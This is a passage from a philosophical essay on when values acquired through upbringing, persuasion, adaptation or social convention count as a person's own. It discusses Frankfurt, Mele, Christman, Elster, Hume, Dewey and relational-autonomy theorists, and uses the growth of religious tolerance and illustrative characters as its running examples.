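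Frankfurt thinks it makes no difference how a person came to have their attitudes. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes a passage in which Frankfurt adds only that the attitudes must fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology. Attitudes implanted by a competent brainwasher would meet that condition.

Mele claims only that some bad histories matter, not that a value needs a good history. His most careful statement is about responsibility for actions. It covers a case in which a woman has become kind through years of effort and could not even have wanted to hurt anyone. Manipulators then give her a killer's values overnight, without her consent, and she acts on them in the morning. Either she can't bring herself to do otherwise, or she could hold back only for the sake of other values the manipulators also gave her. Mele concludes that she did not act freely and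 is not responsible for what she did.

Mele stops at this negative condition because of an imaginary being, Athena, who is magically created as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to drop any of them at once. Athena has no past, but if such a being is possible, her values could still be her own. Hannah can't remember how she became tolerant, so if a value needed the right past, she would have to reconstruct her childhood to show that her tolerance was hers. On Mele's approach, a critic who denies that it is hers has to point to something that went wrong in how she acquired it.

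### Would the person have resisted?

Brainwashing is an easy case. A theory also has to cover sermons, schooling, friendship and war, and for these John Christman offers a general test. Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, counts a desire as autonomous if the person meets four conditions:

1. She was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
2. She did not resist that development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
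3. Her lack of resistance did not come from anything that clouds reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless she had chosen with a clear head to expose herself to it.
4. Her reflection, and the set of desires she ends up with, are minimally rational, meaning that they contain no obvious inconsistency.

Beth fails because she would have fought the brainwashers if she had known about them. Christman's own example is a wife whose culture taught her to be submissive, like the woman described earlier. She then moves to a society full of opportunities for women. Her husband treats her badly but tells her she may leave whenever she likes. She stays because she doesn't want anything else, and she won't listen to people who give her reasons to reconsider. Nobody is holding her back, but Christman thinks she is unfree because her upbringing never let her weigh her emerging values against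 reasonable alternatives.

Christman's conditions are about the process that forms a value, not its result. He compares it to falling in love. People often wouldn't want to love a certain person until they do, and what matters is their attitude to how it came about. In 1689 Thomas thought Dissenters were rebels, and he might have refused to sign a partnership with Samuel if someone had told him it would leave him defending a Presbyterian chapel. That makes him seem like a second Beth, but the relevant question is whether he would have objected to finding out what a man is like by doing business with him. He presumably wouldn't have, since that is how he judged everyone else in Bristol.

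Christman's test is compatible with Dees's claim that part of a conversion to tolerance is purely causal. Christman accepts that many desires change without any reasoning. In those cases, he requires only that the person could have resisted the process and would not try to counteract it if she understood it. Thomas could have resisted by selling his share of the ship.

It is less clear when in a person's life she should be asked the question. Beth would have resisted the night before, but the morning after she might be grateful to the dean. In *Beyond History*, Weimer presses this difficulty with psychological twins, two people with the same mental structure, one of whom got it in the ordinary way and the other from brainwashers. A person's answer to a hypothetical question about her past depends on the mind she has now, so if the brainwashers also removed Beth's objection to brainwashing,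 she will pass the test.

Weimer's objection is more damaging to Christman's later view. In his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, Christman describes autonomy as not feeling alienated from one's values after adequate reflection on oneself, including one's history. A man is alienated from his ambition if he feels it as something foreign that his father put there and wants to be rid of it. Thinking it slightly vulgar isn't enough. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains that Christman does not require people to be able to give up their deepest commitments, because some commitments define a person so completely that the demand would be unrealistic. This makes it easier to count Hannah's commitment as her own, even though she could not bring herself to close a chapel. But the later view leaves the judgment to the present self, which a manipulator may have shaped to accept the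 value.

Perhaps, when an adult already had settled values, both her earlier and her later judgment should count. If she would have resisted the process, her later approval shouldn't count for much until she has lived with the change for a while and learned how it happened. A small child doesn't have settled values yet, so we can only ask the adult she became. This combination is inelegant, but it gives plausible answers for both Beth and Hannah.

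### The fox and the grapes

Religious tolerance is a harder case for this view than brainwashing. Catholics and Protestants accepted tolerance when neither side could win, and they may have come to dislike religious dominance because they couldn't achieve it.

In a fable of Aesop's, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1982) used the fox as a model for adaptive preferences, which are preferences shaped by a person's limited options, to challenge utilitarians, who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. If the fox doesn't want the grapes, a utilitarian has to say that he loses nothing by not being able to reach them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't reach them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him. Similarly, if a town council closed the Catholic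 church and after thirty years no Catholic asked for it back, the council couldn't reasonably cite their silence as a reason to keep it closed.

Elster accepts some ways of adjusting to circumstances, such as character planning, in which a person notices that a wish is hopeless and deliberately tries to want something else. The fox's desires, by contrast, change without his awareness. A violinist who loses a finger and sets out to love teaching is planning her character. If she instead comes to believe that the violin always sounded shrill, she resembles the fox.

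Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the difference between adaptation and planning is important but thinks Elster never explains it properly. Both have causes, so having causes can't be the difference. Adaptation's being unconscious isn't enough either, because hunger and sleepiness usually arise without conscious effort, and it would be strange to call eating a threat to autonomy. (Christman does say that his own desire to sleep is not autonomous when he would rather go on working.) Nor can the difference be that the planner's higher-order desires shape her lower ones. In an example Colburn borrows from Marilyn Friedman, a wife raised to be obedient doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such rebellious desires. If the wish wins, a higher-order desire has prevailed, but she may have it only because nobody ever offered her another kind of life.

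Colburn himself argues that adaptation works through covert influence. An influence is covert, in his sense, if it can explain what a person wants only while it stays hidden from them. The fox could not think "I believe these grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and go on believing it for that reason. Colburn takes another example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. A viewer who learns about the trick may lose the desire, or feel it as an unwanted craving. Or she may reflect that it's a hot evening and she likes ice cream. She then has her own reason for wanting it, and the trick no longer explains her desire.

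This last possibility means that an acquired value can begin covertly and later become a person's own, because the original explanation of why she holds it stops being the true one. It also suggests that a person can test a value herself by finding out where it came from and seeing whether she can still hold it with that in mind.

Colburn offers the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition, and he is right not to call it sufficient. The elders who punished the woman in the closed sect for asking questions acted openly. She could accurately describe how they made her obedient and still be obedient because of what they did.

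The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences more directly. He argues that many of the preferences Elster's followers dismiss are rational and worth pursuing. He separates the good ones from the bad by whether the person would endorse them on reflection. Nearly everyone's preferences about work, marriage and where to live are adapted to what was available, and it would be absurd to discount a village doctor's contentment because she never had the chance to be an astronaut. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that even among the critics, few would disregard such preferences entirely.

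Bruckner admits that he still has to say what kind of reflection is needed. People can endorse irrational preferences, but nobody could meet a demand for full information about every alternative. His defence also brings back the problem of Beth, who endorses her new values as firmly as anyone could. He is convincing that narrow options don't automatically spoil a preference, but endorsement alone can't tell us when they have. (Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader have a different complaint about adaptive preferences, which is that they can lead deprived people to accept deprivation.)

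### Is tolerance a case of sour grapes?

Neither side could win, but on Dees's account most people in the France of 1600 went on wanting victory, unlike the fox, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Étienne still wanted a wholly Catholic France and was frustrated that he couldn't have it. So the impossibility of winning did not by itself produce tolerance, by adaptation or in any other way.

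Ruth hasn't stopped wanting what she can't have, either. She still objects to Catholic doctrine and would be glad if her neighbours gave it up. The man in her town who says it never mattered which church anyone went to is more like the fox. If he came to think so only because his side couldn't win, he has a sour-grapes preference, but the attitude he has acquired is indifference.

A critic might reply that the sour grape is forced conversion, not religious unity. On this view, people who could no longer force anyone to convert conveniently decided that forced faith was worthless. There is probably some truth in this, since people weary of conflict are receptive to the argument that persecution is useless. But Castellio was defending freedom of conscience in 1554, some years before the French wars began, so the deadlock in those wars can't explain why he believed in it. And people who accept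 an argument because it suits them may later discover that it is a good argument.

Christman compares a slave who stops wanting to leave because of his chains with a Tibetan monk who has meditated in one room for years and already has no wish to go anywhere when somebody chains the door. Both men are content while confined, but only the slave's contentment is a product of his confinement. Castellio resembles the monk because his tolerance was not a product of constraint. Most Europeans who became tolerant did so after they were constrained, so we need some way to tell whether the constraint was the reason.

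Elster suggests looking at what happens when the situation changes back. He discusses a farm worker who doesn't want to move to the city but, once he has moved, comes to prefer it. The worker may have learned what city life is like, or he may simply have resigned himself to it. If he learned something, he will probably still prefer the city after a return to the farm. If he was resigned, he will resign himself to the farm just as easily. Elster later made this into a formal condition on autonomous preferences. Write P₁ for what a person strictly prefers when one set of options is open, and P₂ for what they strictly prefer when the set is different. Then for no two alternatives x and y should it be true that

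x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Under Elster's condition, a preference may fade into indifference when the options change, but it should not reverse. Someone violates the condition if they sincerely prefer toleration to the supremacy of their own church while the sides are evenly matched, but prefer supremacy as soon as victory is possible. Rawls asks a similar question about a group that becomes dominant, but he wants to know why the group keeps the peace, while Elster wants to know how its preferences arose.

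The evidence from England is mixed. By the early eighteenth century, the danger that had driven Anglicans and Dissenters together was receding. A Tory majority passed a law in 1711 against Dissenters who took Anglican communion to qualify for office, and another in 1714 against Dissenters' schools. Some Anglicans, evidently, had been tolerant only while they needed the Dissenters' help. But Parliament repealed both laws in 1719, which suggests that many other Anglicans still preferred tolerance when they no longer needed that help.

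We shouldn't rely too heavily on the criterion, though. Elster warns that a preference can be irreversible because of addiction, and that people can sometimes unlearn what they have learned. Christman's example of the submissive wife shows that a preference can meet the criterion and still be suspect. Her options widened enormously, but her desires stayed as her upbringing had left them.

A person can also fail the test for reasons other than sour grapes. Suppose the Catholics in Ruth's town gained a majority, began closing Protestant schools, and then lost power again. If Ruth now wanted some restrictions on their church, her preference would have reversed because of what they had done, not because of what had become possible. So a reversal is evidence of sour grapes mainly when nothing else has changed. If a man praises religious freedom for twenty years and drops it as soon as his party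 wins an election, without having learned anything new about the other side, it is fair to conclude that the balance of power was sustaining his preference and that his tolerance, even if sincere, was never very securely his own.

### Legitimate and illegitimate value change

Nora Ammann (2023) takes up the same question for values in general in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays about the influence of AI systems on people. She argues that human values are malleable, and that some changes are legitimate and others are not. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it came to power even if it governs badly. Similarly, whether a value change is legitimate depends on how it came about, whatever one thinks of the new value.

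In each of Ammann's examples, someone comes to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz, but a video platform keeps recommending clips about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed. Ammann thinks Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's isn't, because Daniel directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. She finds Finley's case unclear. Finley could have stopped watching, but the platform's owners designed it largely to make money, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

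From this she derives two errors that designers of AI systems can make. A system may change people's values illegitimately, as the cult did. It may also prevent legitimate changes, for example by holding people to an overly precise statement of what they value now, so that they stop exploring. The second error is easy to overlook. An adviser who faithfully served the churches of 1600 and protected their members from every influence that might weaken their zeal would have manipulated nobody, but would have kept Thomas from ever trusting Samuel.

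Ammann accepts that, by her criterion, using a button to make everyone in the world peaceful would be illegitimate unless people had some way to back out. Mele reaches a similar judgment about a boy called Mike, who is a little rascal until manipulators replace his values with kind ones in his sleep. Mele is strongly disinclined to give Mike credit for the kindness he shows the next morning. But if a button could have ended the wars of religion in 1562, it would have saved an enormous number of lives, and many people would press it. They could consistently admit that the resulting tolerance was not yet anyone's own, because whether to bring about a change is a separate question from whose values result from it.

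Requiring that people be able to turn back may also be too demanding. One reader of the essays compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Rawls's citizens, for example, give up for good the hope of making their own religion supreme, and the security they gain depends on its being hard to turn back. Ammann saw some force in this objection but worried that it would excuse too much. For a change as large as the growth of religious tolerance, which nobody directed, her criterion works best if we apply it to individuals. Thomas, for instance, could decide what to make of Samuel even though no one in Bristol could stop the war with France.

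Open persuasion can change people's opinions more than hidden persuasion does. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to persuade them. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study on conspiracy theories, likewise reports that warning people that an AI would try to persuade them did not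 detectably weaken its effect.

These experiments measured opinions and beliefs, not values. A person can change her mind about a tax because of a new fact and still care about all the same things. The stealthy chatbot's designers hid their purpose, but the chatbot was not covert in Colburn's stricter sense, because it used arguments that a user might still think were good after finding out. The results still count against the suspicion that a large change of mind must be due to manipulation. People may change most when they know that someone is trying to change them and can answer back, as Thomas could with Samuel.

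### No child chooses its upbringing

Hannah did not know that her parents were shaping her values, and could not have resisted if she had. The same is true of everyone, so if a value is a person's own only when they could have resisted its formation, no one seems to have any values of their own. This is a version of the regress that Cyr used to defend Frankfurt, and it is the most serious objection to any view on which a value's history matters.

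Christman concedes that his 1991 conditions apply directly only to adults whose childhoods were not manipulative, and he calls the assumption of such a childhood "highly artificial". For traits formed in childhood, he asks adults to look back at how they were formed. Suppose a woman's parents and teachers shaped parts of her character. Those parts are not autonomous if she sees that the methods were ones she would not have wanted, or if her conditioning was so manipulative that she can't think clearly about it. If she can think clearly about it and doesn't object, those parts are autonomous, even though she had no say at the time.

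Mele can answer more simply, because he never required people to have chosen their values. Being brought up is not in itself manipulation. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, goes further and suggests that we might have had no values if family, friends and culture had not shaped them. If so, the complaint about Hannah's parents can't be that they influenced her, because she would not have been freer without such influence.

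But if early influence is unavoidable, its form may not matter. Michael McKenna argues that when children first become slightly responsible for what they do, it is "just dumb luck what values they start with". For such children, he thinks, only the content of the values matters, and some values are so objectionable that they impair a child's ability to act morally. Mele replies with Mickey, a kind little boy who has not yet done anything for which he is responsible. Manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something nasty. It seems unfair to blame him. Mele explains this partly by pointing out that Mickey had already begun to learn from the consequences of his actions and adjust his behaviour, so he had a small share in making himself kind, which the manipulators took from him.

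This is a good reply, and it fits what upbringing is like. Children try things out, argue, watch how people react and decide whom to copy. Hannah at six could ask why Samuel's family had no bishop, and at twelve she could notice that her parents' explanation was not very convincing. She gained influence over her values gradually, long before she could have defended them to a stranger. Ishtiyaque Haji, whose view Mele also describes, accordingly uses separate standards for childhood and for later life. He does not think a person needs a past, but anyone who has one must have had the right sort.

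People like the woman from the sect pose a harder problem. When she looks back, she approves of the elders' punishments because they taught her to. Christman can say that she is unable to reflect clearly, but he needs some way to distinguish this inability from honest reflection that favours the elders. It may help to see whether she can state the case against obedience in terms that someone who has left the sect would recognise, and whether she can consider it without panic. Both abilities come in degrees, and an outsider could easily misjudge them, so it seems better to accept that some values are only partly a person's own than to draw a sharp line.

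### The merchant, the shipowner and his granddaughter

Étienne doesn't value tolerance, so the history to examine is that of his hostility to the Huguenots. If he learned it from priests who treated every question as a sign of heresy, and would resent this if he saw it clearly, then the hostility is less his own than Frankfurt would say. If he came to it by weighing what both sides taught, it is his own, however much harm it does. His fear of the Crown has not made him tolerant, but it could still lead him, like the fox with the grapes, to stop caring about what he can't have. After thirty years of enforced peace, he might say that he had never cared much what the Huguenots believed.

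Thomas's trust in Samuel largely meets this view's standard. It grew over ten years out of an ordinary partnership that he could have left, and it rests on something that really happened, so he could learn how it came about without losing it. A war he didn't choose helped bring it about, and fear of invasion may have clouded his judgement when he first agreed to work with a Presbyterian. But that fear can't explain why he defended the chapel a decade later, when doing so required some sacrifice. It is less clear that his wish to keep Catholics out of public life is his own. If it comes from years of rumours about plots, and he has never tested it by getting to know a Catholic, it may be the kind of attitude that Christman's third condition excludes.

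Hannah's tolerance is her own if her parents raised her roughly as we have supposed, by example and by answering her questions. She needn't have chosen it or be able to give it up. She can read about the wars, see that her family's principles began in exhaustion and a common fear of France, and find that she still has reasons to leave the Presbyterians alone. If her parents had beaten her into hating Presbyterians, the hatred would not be fully hers, even if she now approved of it. But if they had patiently and affectionately taught her the same hatred, letting her argue and meet Presbyterians, it could be as much her own as her tolerance is.

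## The view that all human values are made in social life

Some philosophers think everyone's values take shape among other people. Asking whether Hannah's parents gave her a value or imposed one on her suggests that she already had values of her own, which these philosophers deny. If they are right, she had no earlier, unsocial values that could make her tolerance look foreign, and the fact that a value came from others is no reason to doubt that it is one's own.

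The claim is easy to exaggerate, since babies want food and comfort before anyone has taught them anything. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), the American philosopher John Dewey argued more carefully that people are born with impulses, but that what an impulse comes to mean depends on how others respond to it. A child's anger can turn into sulking, a taste for revenge or indignation at injustice. Étienne and Hannah may have been born with the same temper, but it did not yet contain a value for or against heretics. The argument that genes can't specify ideas people have to learn supports Dewey's weaker claim too.

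### Hume on how a convention becomes a virtue

Respect for property is the classic example of a value that people made together. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume asks how people came to leave each other's possessions alone and, separately, why they came to think it right.

People are badly equipped to feed, clothe and shelter themselves alone. Together they are stronger, can specialise, and can help each other through bad luck. They first discover this in families, which sexual attraction and love of children hold together before anyone has thought about the advantages. Larger societies are harder to sustain because people are generous mainly to their relatives and friends, and possessions are scarce and easy to take. A thief can also use stolen possessions as well as their owner could, which is not true of health or peace of mind.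 Even a loving father may therefore take from strangers to provide for his family.

Hume thinks our untaught moral feelings are no help, because they share this partiality. We blame a man who puts a chance acquaintance before his own children. The remedy has to come from a convention. I see that it is in my interest to leave your goods alone if you leave mine alone, you see the same, and each of us knows that the other sees it. We need not promise anything, just as two men can row a boat together without exchanging promises. The rule gains force slowly, as people suffer when it is broken and grow confident that others will keep it. They don't need a nobler motive to overcome their greed, because they gain more with the rule than without it.

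A single just act may do harm. Hume's example is a good man who returns a fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot". The benefit comes from the whole practice of justice, so it makes sense to take part only if others do.

In a small group everyone can see that theft threatens the peace, but in a nation people lose sight of this when they are tempted to steal. They still notice when others steal. Even if the theft doesn't affect them, they share the victim's distress through sympathy, and they call conduct that distresses them in this way a vice. They then apply the same standard to themselves, partly because they also sympathise with what others think of them. Sympathy with the public interest therefore led people to approve of rules they had established out of self-interest.

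Politicians, parents and the desire for a good reputation strengthen this approval. Some writers of Hume's time suggested that politicians invented morality to make people easier to govern. Hume replies that words like "honourable" would have meant nothing to people who had no moral feelings for politicians to appeal to.

Hume describes the laws of justice as necessary but "entirely artificial, and of human invention". A bridge is artificial in the same way, yet it carries people across the river, and not just any design would have worked. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he adds that the rules are not arbitrary, and that in an inventive species such an obvious and necessary invention may even be called natural. Justice does depend on circumstances, since nobody would have any use for it if goods were as plentiful as air or everyone loved strangers as they love themselves. Tolerance would likewise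 be useless in a town where everybody agreed about religion, but that doesn't make it less real in Ruth's town.

Hume also denies that people ever lived without such rules for long. He argues that every parent has to settle who owns what to keep the peace among the children, so humanity's first condition was already social and the "state of nature" is a fiction. He thinks that principles taught in infancy can become almost as firm as those "most essential to our natures". On this account, we should not expect Hannah to remember learning tolerance, or any other value that her society had practised for two generations.

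The history of tolerance partly fits Hume's pattern. Ruth's grandparents kept the peace out of self-interest, and Ruth, who has never needed the truce to protect her, is distressed when someone harasses her neighbours. But a convention about property works because each side mainly wants to keep its own goods. Étienne wants the Huguenots to be saved, and an agreement to leave each other's churches alone doesn't achieve that. Sympathy won't necessarily make him tolerant either, since he may feel it for the children he thinks Huguenot preachers are leading to hell. Hume's account is better at explaining how people come to approve of a peace they already see as good for them than how they come to see it that way.

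Hume also warns that sympathy is too weak to control our passions, although it is strong enough to shape what we praise and blame. People may therefore approve of tolerance long before they would give up anything for it. Mark, who praises religious freedom in public but votes against the Catholic school, may still be at this stage.

### Trying a value out, and answering other people

Dewey thought that people keep remaking their values by trying to live by them. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he distinguished prizing something, or holding it dear, from appraising it, or judging whether it deserves to be prized, given what it takes to get it and what follows. He retold a comic story by Charles Lamb in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if we could judge an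 end without considering the means.

When people learn what a goal requires, they may change the goal as well as the method. Imagine a Catholic bishop who wants all of France to belong to one church. He supports the use of soldiers, but they ruin towns, and the people they convert lie about what they believe. He might look for gentler methods, or he might realise that he never wanted a church full of liars and come to value sincere belief more than unity. In the second case, his values have changed, and his experience gave him a reason to change them.

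On this view, a value's social origin is no special reason to doubt it. Every value is provisional, whether the motive behind it is inborn or learned from parents, and people find out whether it is worth keeping by acting on it. But this test requires people to agree on what counts as a bad result. Étienne believes that the main benefits of suppressing heresy come after death, where nobody can check. He could walk through the ruined towns and still think the suppression was justified. A follower of Dewey could reply that no one should base policy on claims that experience can't test, but Étienne would reject that standard too.

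The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor emphasizes conversation more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* quotes his remark that we define our identity "in dialogue with, sometimes in struggle against" what the people who matter to us want to see in us. By identity he means a person's sense of who they are and what is important to them. Taylor thinks the dialogue with our parents continues within us after they die. In his view, even hermits define their identity in dialogue, because they are talking to God.

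Because Taylor mentions struggle, his view allows that people form values by reacting against others as well as by absorbing what they are told. If Hannah's brother grew sick of his parents' broad-mindedness and demanded that the council close the chapel, his intolerance would be a response to them, and as much a product of the family as her tolerance. We couldn't find either sibling's real values by subtracting everyone else's influence, just as we couldn't find the words that are truly Hannah's by removing all the ones she learned from somebody.

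### How people learn to want new things

Some psychologists have tried to explain how social life produces values. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, traces the ten values in his theory to three requirements every society faces: people's biological needs, their need to coordinate, and the survival of groups. Loyalty and obedience are useful in any family or village, while universalism, which includes tolerance, takes more experience to develop.

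*VALUENET* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a paper on chatbots, reproduces Schwartz's explanation. Universalism serves survival needs, but people don't recognise these needs until they meet others from outside their extended family and close circle, and notice that natural resources are scarce. They may then realise, as Ruth's grandparents did by fighting, that failing to accept people who are different and treat them justly will lead to "life-threatening strife". So the need for tolerance may be universal even though many societies have not valued it.

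But strife can also teach the opposite lesson. Schwartz reports that people usually come to care more about values they can easily pursue, and less about those they can't, rather like the fox with the grapes. Security and power are exceptions, which people value more when they lack them. War should therefore make people care more about safety, and a frightened town can look for safety by driving strangers out as well as by accepting them. Schwartz explains how people could learn tolerance from conflict, but not why the English learned it sooner than the French. (Whether meeting outsiders changes people's values at all is a matter for experiments.)

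Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, describe the learning in more detail. They use "value" more narrowly than most philosophers do, to mean how much someone wants or dislikes an outcome for its own sake. They assume that some of these wants and dislikes, including the desire for food, company and knowledge and the dislike of pain, are innate and the same in every culture. People acquire others in three ways.

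The first is direct conditioned reinforcement, in which something neutral becomes desirable because it regularly comes before something a creature already wants. In one experiment, researchers showed rats a visual signal before giving them sugar water. They then put the rats off the sugar by pairing it with a chemical that made them ill. When the rats later had a lever that produced only the signal, they pressed it repeatedly. They no longer wanted the sugar, so they must have come to want the signal for itself.

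In the second, vicarious way, a person watches it happen to somebody else. Children who saw other children receive a signal and then a reward were later more likely to act to get the signal than children who had seen neither. Rigoli and Lennon think that stories and rumours can have the same effect, so a whole village can learn from something that happened to one family.

The third is imitation. Giving children aged three to five a plastic disc for each correct answer made no difference to how well they did. After they watched other children receive discs, they did better on a new task when discs were the reward. Rigoli and Lennon infer that the children saw that their peers wanted the discs and began to want them too. People are more likely to imitate those who are similar to them, skilled or of high status, and children are especially likely to copy someone who is trying to teach them.

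Thomas learned mainly in the first way, because trusting Samuel turned out well for him. Hannah could have learned in the other two ways, by hearing about the lost ship and copying her parents. The rats kept wanting something after the original reason had gone, as did the woman who took up the violin to please her father. People could likewise stay tolerant after tolerance stopped being useful.

However, a preference for a lever or a plastic disc is very different from a commitment that someone uses to judge laws and neighbours. The children may have wanted the discs because they thought having them would impress people. Rigoli and Lennon acknowledge this kind of problem when they discuss someone who copies a celebrity's haircut, either because he has come to like it or because he hopes it will make him popular. They say that researchers don't yet know when copying produces a new end rather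 than only a new means.

Rigoli and Lennon also use the theory to explain how a society's values change. When conditions change, some people have new experiences and begin to want new things, but most go on imitating the majority, which still has the old values. After the Black Death killed a third of Europe's population, peasants could bargain harder with their landlords. They suggest that the peasants came to value freedom as a result, and cite the many peasant revolts as evidence. But the peasants may always have wanted freedom and rebelled once they had a better chance of getting it. The point about imitation is more persuasive, and would help explain why hatred of heretics outlasted the conditions that produced it, and why English tolerance survived after the danger from France had receded.

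### Does tolerance have to become a shared value?

Rawls hoped that citizens would come to affirm toleration for moral reasons of their own. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that a stable society needs people to converge on values. They argue against the idea that AI systems should serve a single set of human values that everyone would accept after enough reflection. They would rather ask how people who will go on disagreeing can live together.

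The image of a quilt comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together pieces of many colours rather than to seeing some deep truth more clearly. The patches stand for communities with different values, and the stitches stand for conventions, norms and institutions such as traffic laws, courts and parliaments. Members of opposing parties can pass a law together without agreeing on what is good, as long as they follow the legislature's rules.

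People keep to such rules for various reasons. They may accept a judge's decision because they think the procedure was legitimate, obey a law they hate because the state enforces it, protect a system that benefits them, or carry on as before. Leibo and colleagues give the example of desegregation in the United States, which the federal government enforced after the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools. Many white Southerners obeyed without changing their minds. On this view, Étienne doesn't have to learn the right value to be a full citizen. If the institutions work, his neighbours can be safe even while he thinks they deserve to be suppressed.

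This is a stronger claim than Gray and Horton's defence of a truce, because it treats deep disagreement as the normal condition of any society. It is right about much of everyday peace. Drivers, for example, cross a junction without asking about each other's values. It also corrects the impression that a town has to make everyone like Étienne become like Hannah.

The Edict of Nantes set up institutions for managing religious conflict, and they failed when the people in charge stopped wanting them to work. Leibo and colleagues answer that power should be spread across many centres so that no group can dominate. The collapse of the edict fits their warning, since the French Crown was becoming stronger in the seventeenth century. But people also have to defend the division of power when their own side could gain by ending it, and some of them must do so for reasons other than advantage.

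Leibo and colleagues partly concede this. They accept that peaceful coexistence often relies on widely held norms about procedure and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, though they regard these as products of history rather than timeless truths. Someone who accepts a ruling against her own church because the court was fair already has a value, even if it isn't tolerance. So a society probably needs some shared values, but fewer than Rawls wanted, and it can manage even if many citizens don't share them. Whether a town needs everyone to be tolerant is a different question from whether Hannah's tolerance is her own.

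### What separates learning from domination?

Rigoli and Lennon's main example is a medieval French serf. His lord punishes disobedience, he sees other serfs obey, and he eventually comes to value obedience for its own sake. The serf learns in much the same way as Thomas and Hannah. If all values are social, we can't object that the lord has replaced the serf's real values with false ones. But then it is unclear how the serf's obedience differs from Thomas's trust in Samuel.

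Hume's account suggests one difference. The rule about property is a convention because everyone who follows it has an interest in the others following it too. Thomas and Samuel both gain if each pays his debts, whereas serfs' obedience mainly benefits the lord. This difference helps, but who gains from a rule depends on what we compare it with. Hume says every individual gains from justice because the alternative is the collapse of society, and by that standard a serf might gain from serfdom too.

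A group of mostly feminist philosophers has worked on this problem under the name of relational autonomy, also the title of a 2000 collection edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar. Mackenzie, in *Relational autonomy*, explains that such theories are about both the social side of self-government and the ways oppression impairs it. These philosophers reject the ideal of the self-made man who needs nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jennifer Nedelsky as saying that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships" with parents, teachers, friends and others. On this view, what matters is how an influence affects a person's ability to judge, not how much influence there is.

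Diana Meyers describes this ability as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself, which some kinds of upbringing damage. She discusses education programmes for women in places where female genital cutting is customary. One had participants imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but belonged to another culture. This helped them think better about the custom while leaving the conclusion to them. The elders of the closed sect, by contrast, discouraged such thinking by punishing questions.

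A person can have these skills and still not trust herself to use them. Paul Benson imagines an excitable, passionate woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her as mentally unstable. She trusts him and the medical science of her day, so she comes to believe that she is incompetent. She reasons well, and she doesn't resist what is happening because she has respectable grounds for the belief. Christman's 1991 test would therefore have trouble explaining what is wrong. Benson argues that she no longer regards herself as fit to answer for her own conduct.

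Andrea Westlund makes this kind of answerability central. She compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place. One is prepared to listen and respond to critics, even if they never convince her, and the other is not. Westlund thinks only the first woman governs herself. This seems the most useful reply to the question of whether a value is one's own. It doesn't require a self that existed before society, since people learn from each other how to give and ask for reasons, or a conclusion that outsiders like. But people can also be trained to give fluent answers. The serf's priest might teach him a reply to every objection, so we would also need to know whether he can take in an objection he hasn't heard before.

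Marina Oshana thinks all these accounts focus too much on the mind. She holds that people are autonomous only if they have real power over the important matters in their lives. A serf lacks this power however he feels about his lord. So does a woman under the Taliban who may not earn a living or travel without a male relative's permission, even if she approves of these rules. A newly released prisoner has this power, even if he would rather go back to prison. Oshana locates the domination in the lord's power, not in the serf's wish to obey, which explains why the serf's contentment doesn't make serfdom acceptable.

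But a person can lack control over their life and still own their values. As a Dissenter, Samuel had fewer rights than Thomas and so less control over his life, yet nobody would conclude that his faith was less his own. Oshana's theory can allow for this because it is about a person's whole condition, and someone who lacks autonomy overall may still have it with regard to particular values.

In *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, Khader (2020) also worries about theories like Oshana's. If people lack autonomy just because they are oppressed, others may feel entitled to overrule them for their own good. Khader takes an example from Uma Narayan, of women who veil partly because they live on the income from a shrine, which depends on their appearing pure. A reformer who closed the shrine to free them would leave them poorer. The women may understand their situation better than the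 reformer does, but a reformer who treated their objections as a symptom of oppression would never find that out. So even if a value is only partly a person's own, it can still have authority for people who want to help her.

Mackenzie suggests that these philosophers are describing different dimensions of autonomy: having real opportunities, having the skills to run one's life, and seeing oneself as entitled to do so. The serf clearly lacks the first. Whether his obedience is his own depends more on the other two, and therefore on whether his upbringing left him able to question the lord and to think that his questions counted. Relational theorists can therefore separate learning from domination, but only if they ask, much as Christman does, how a particular value was taught and what the person can now do with it, rather than just pointing out that values are social.

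### What the three owe to other people

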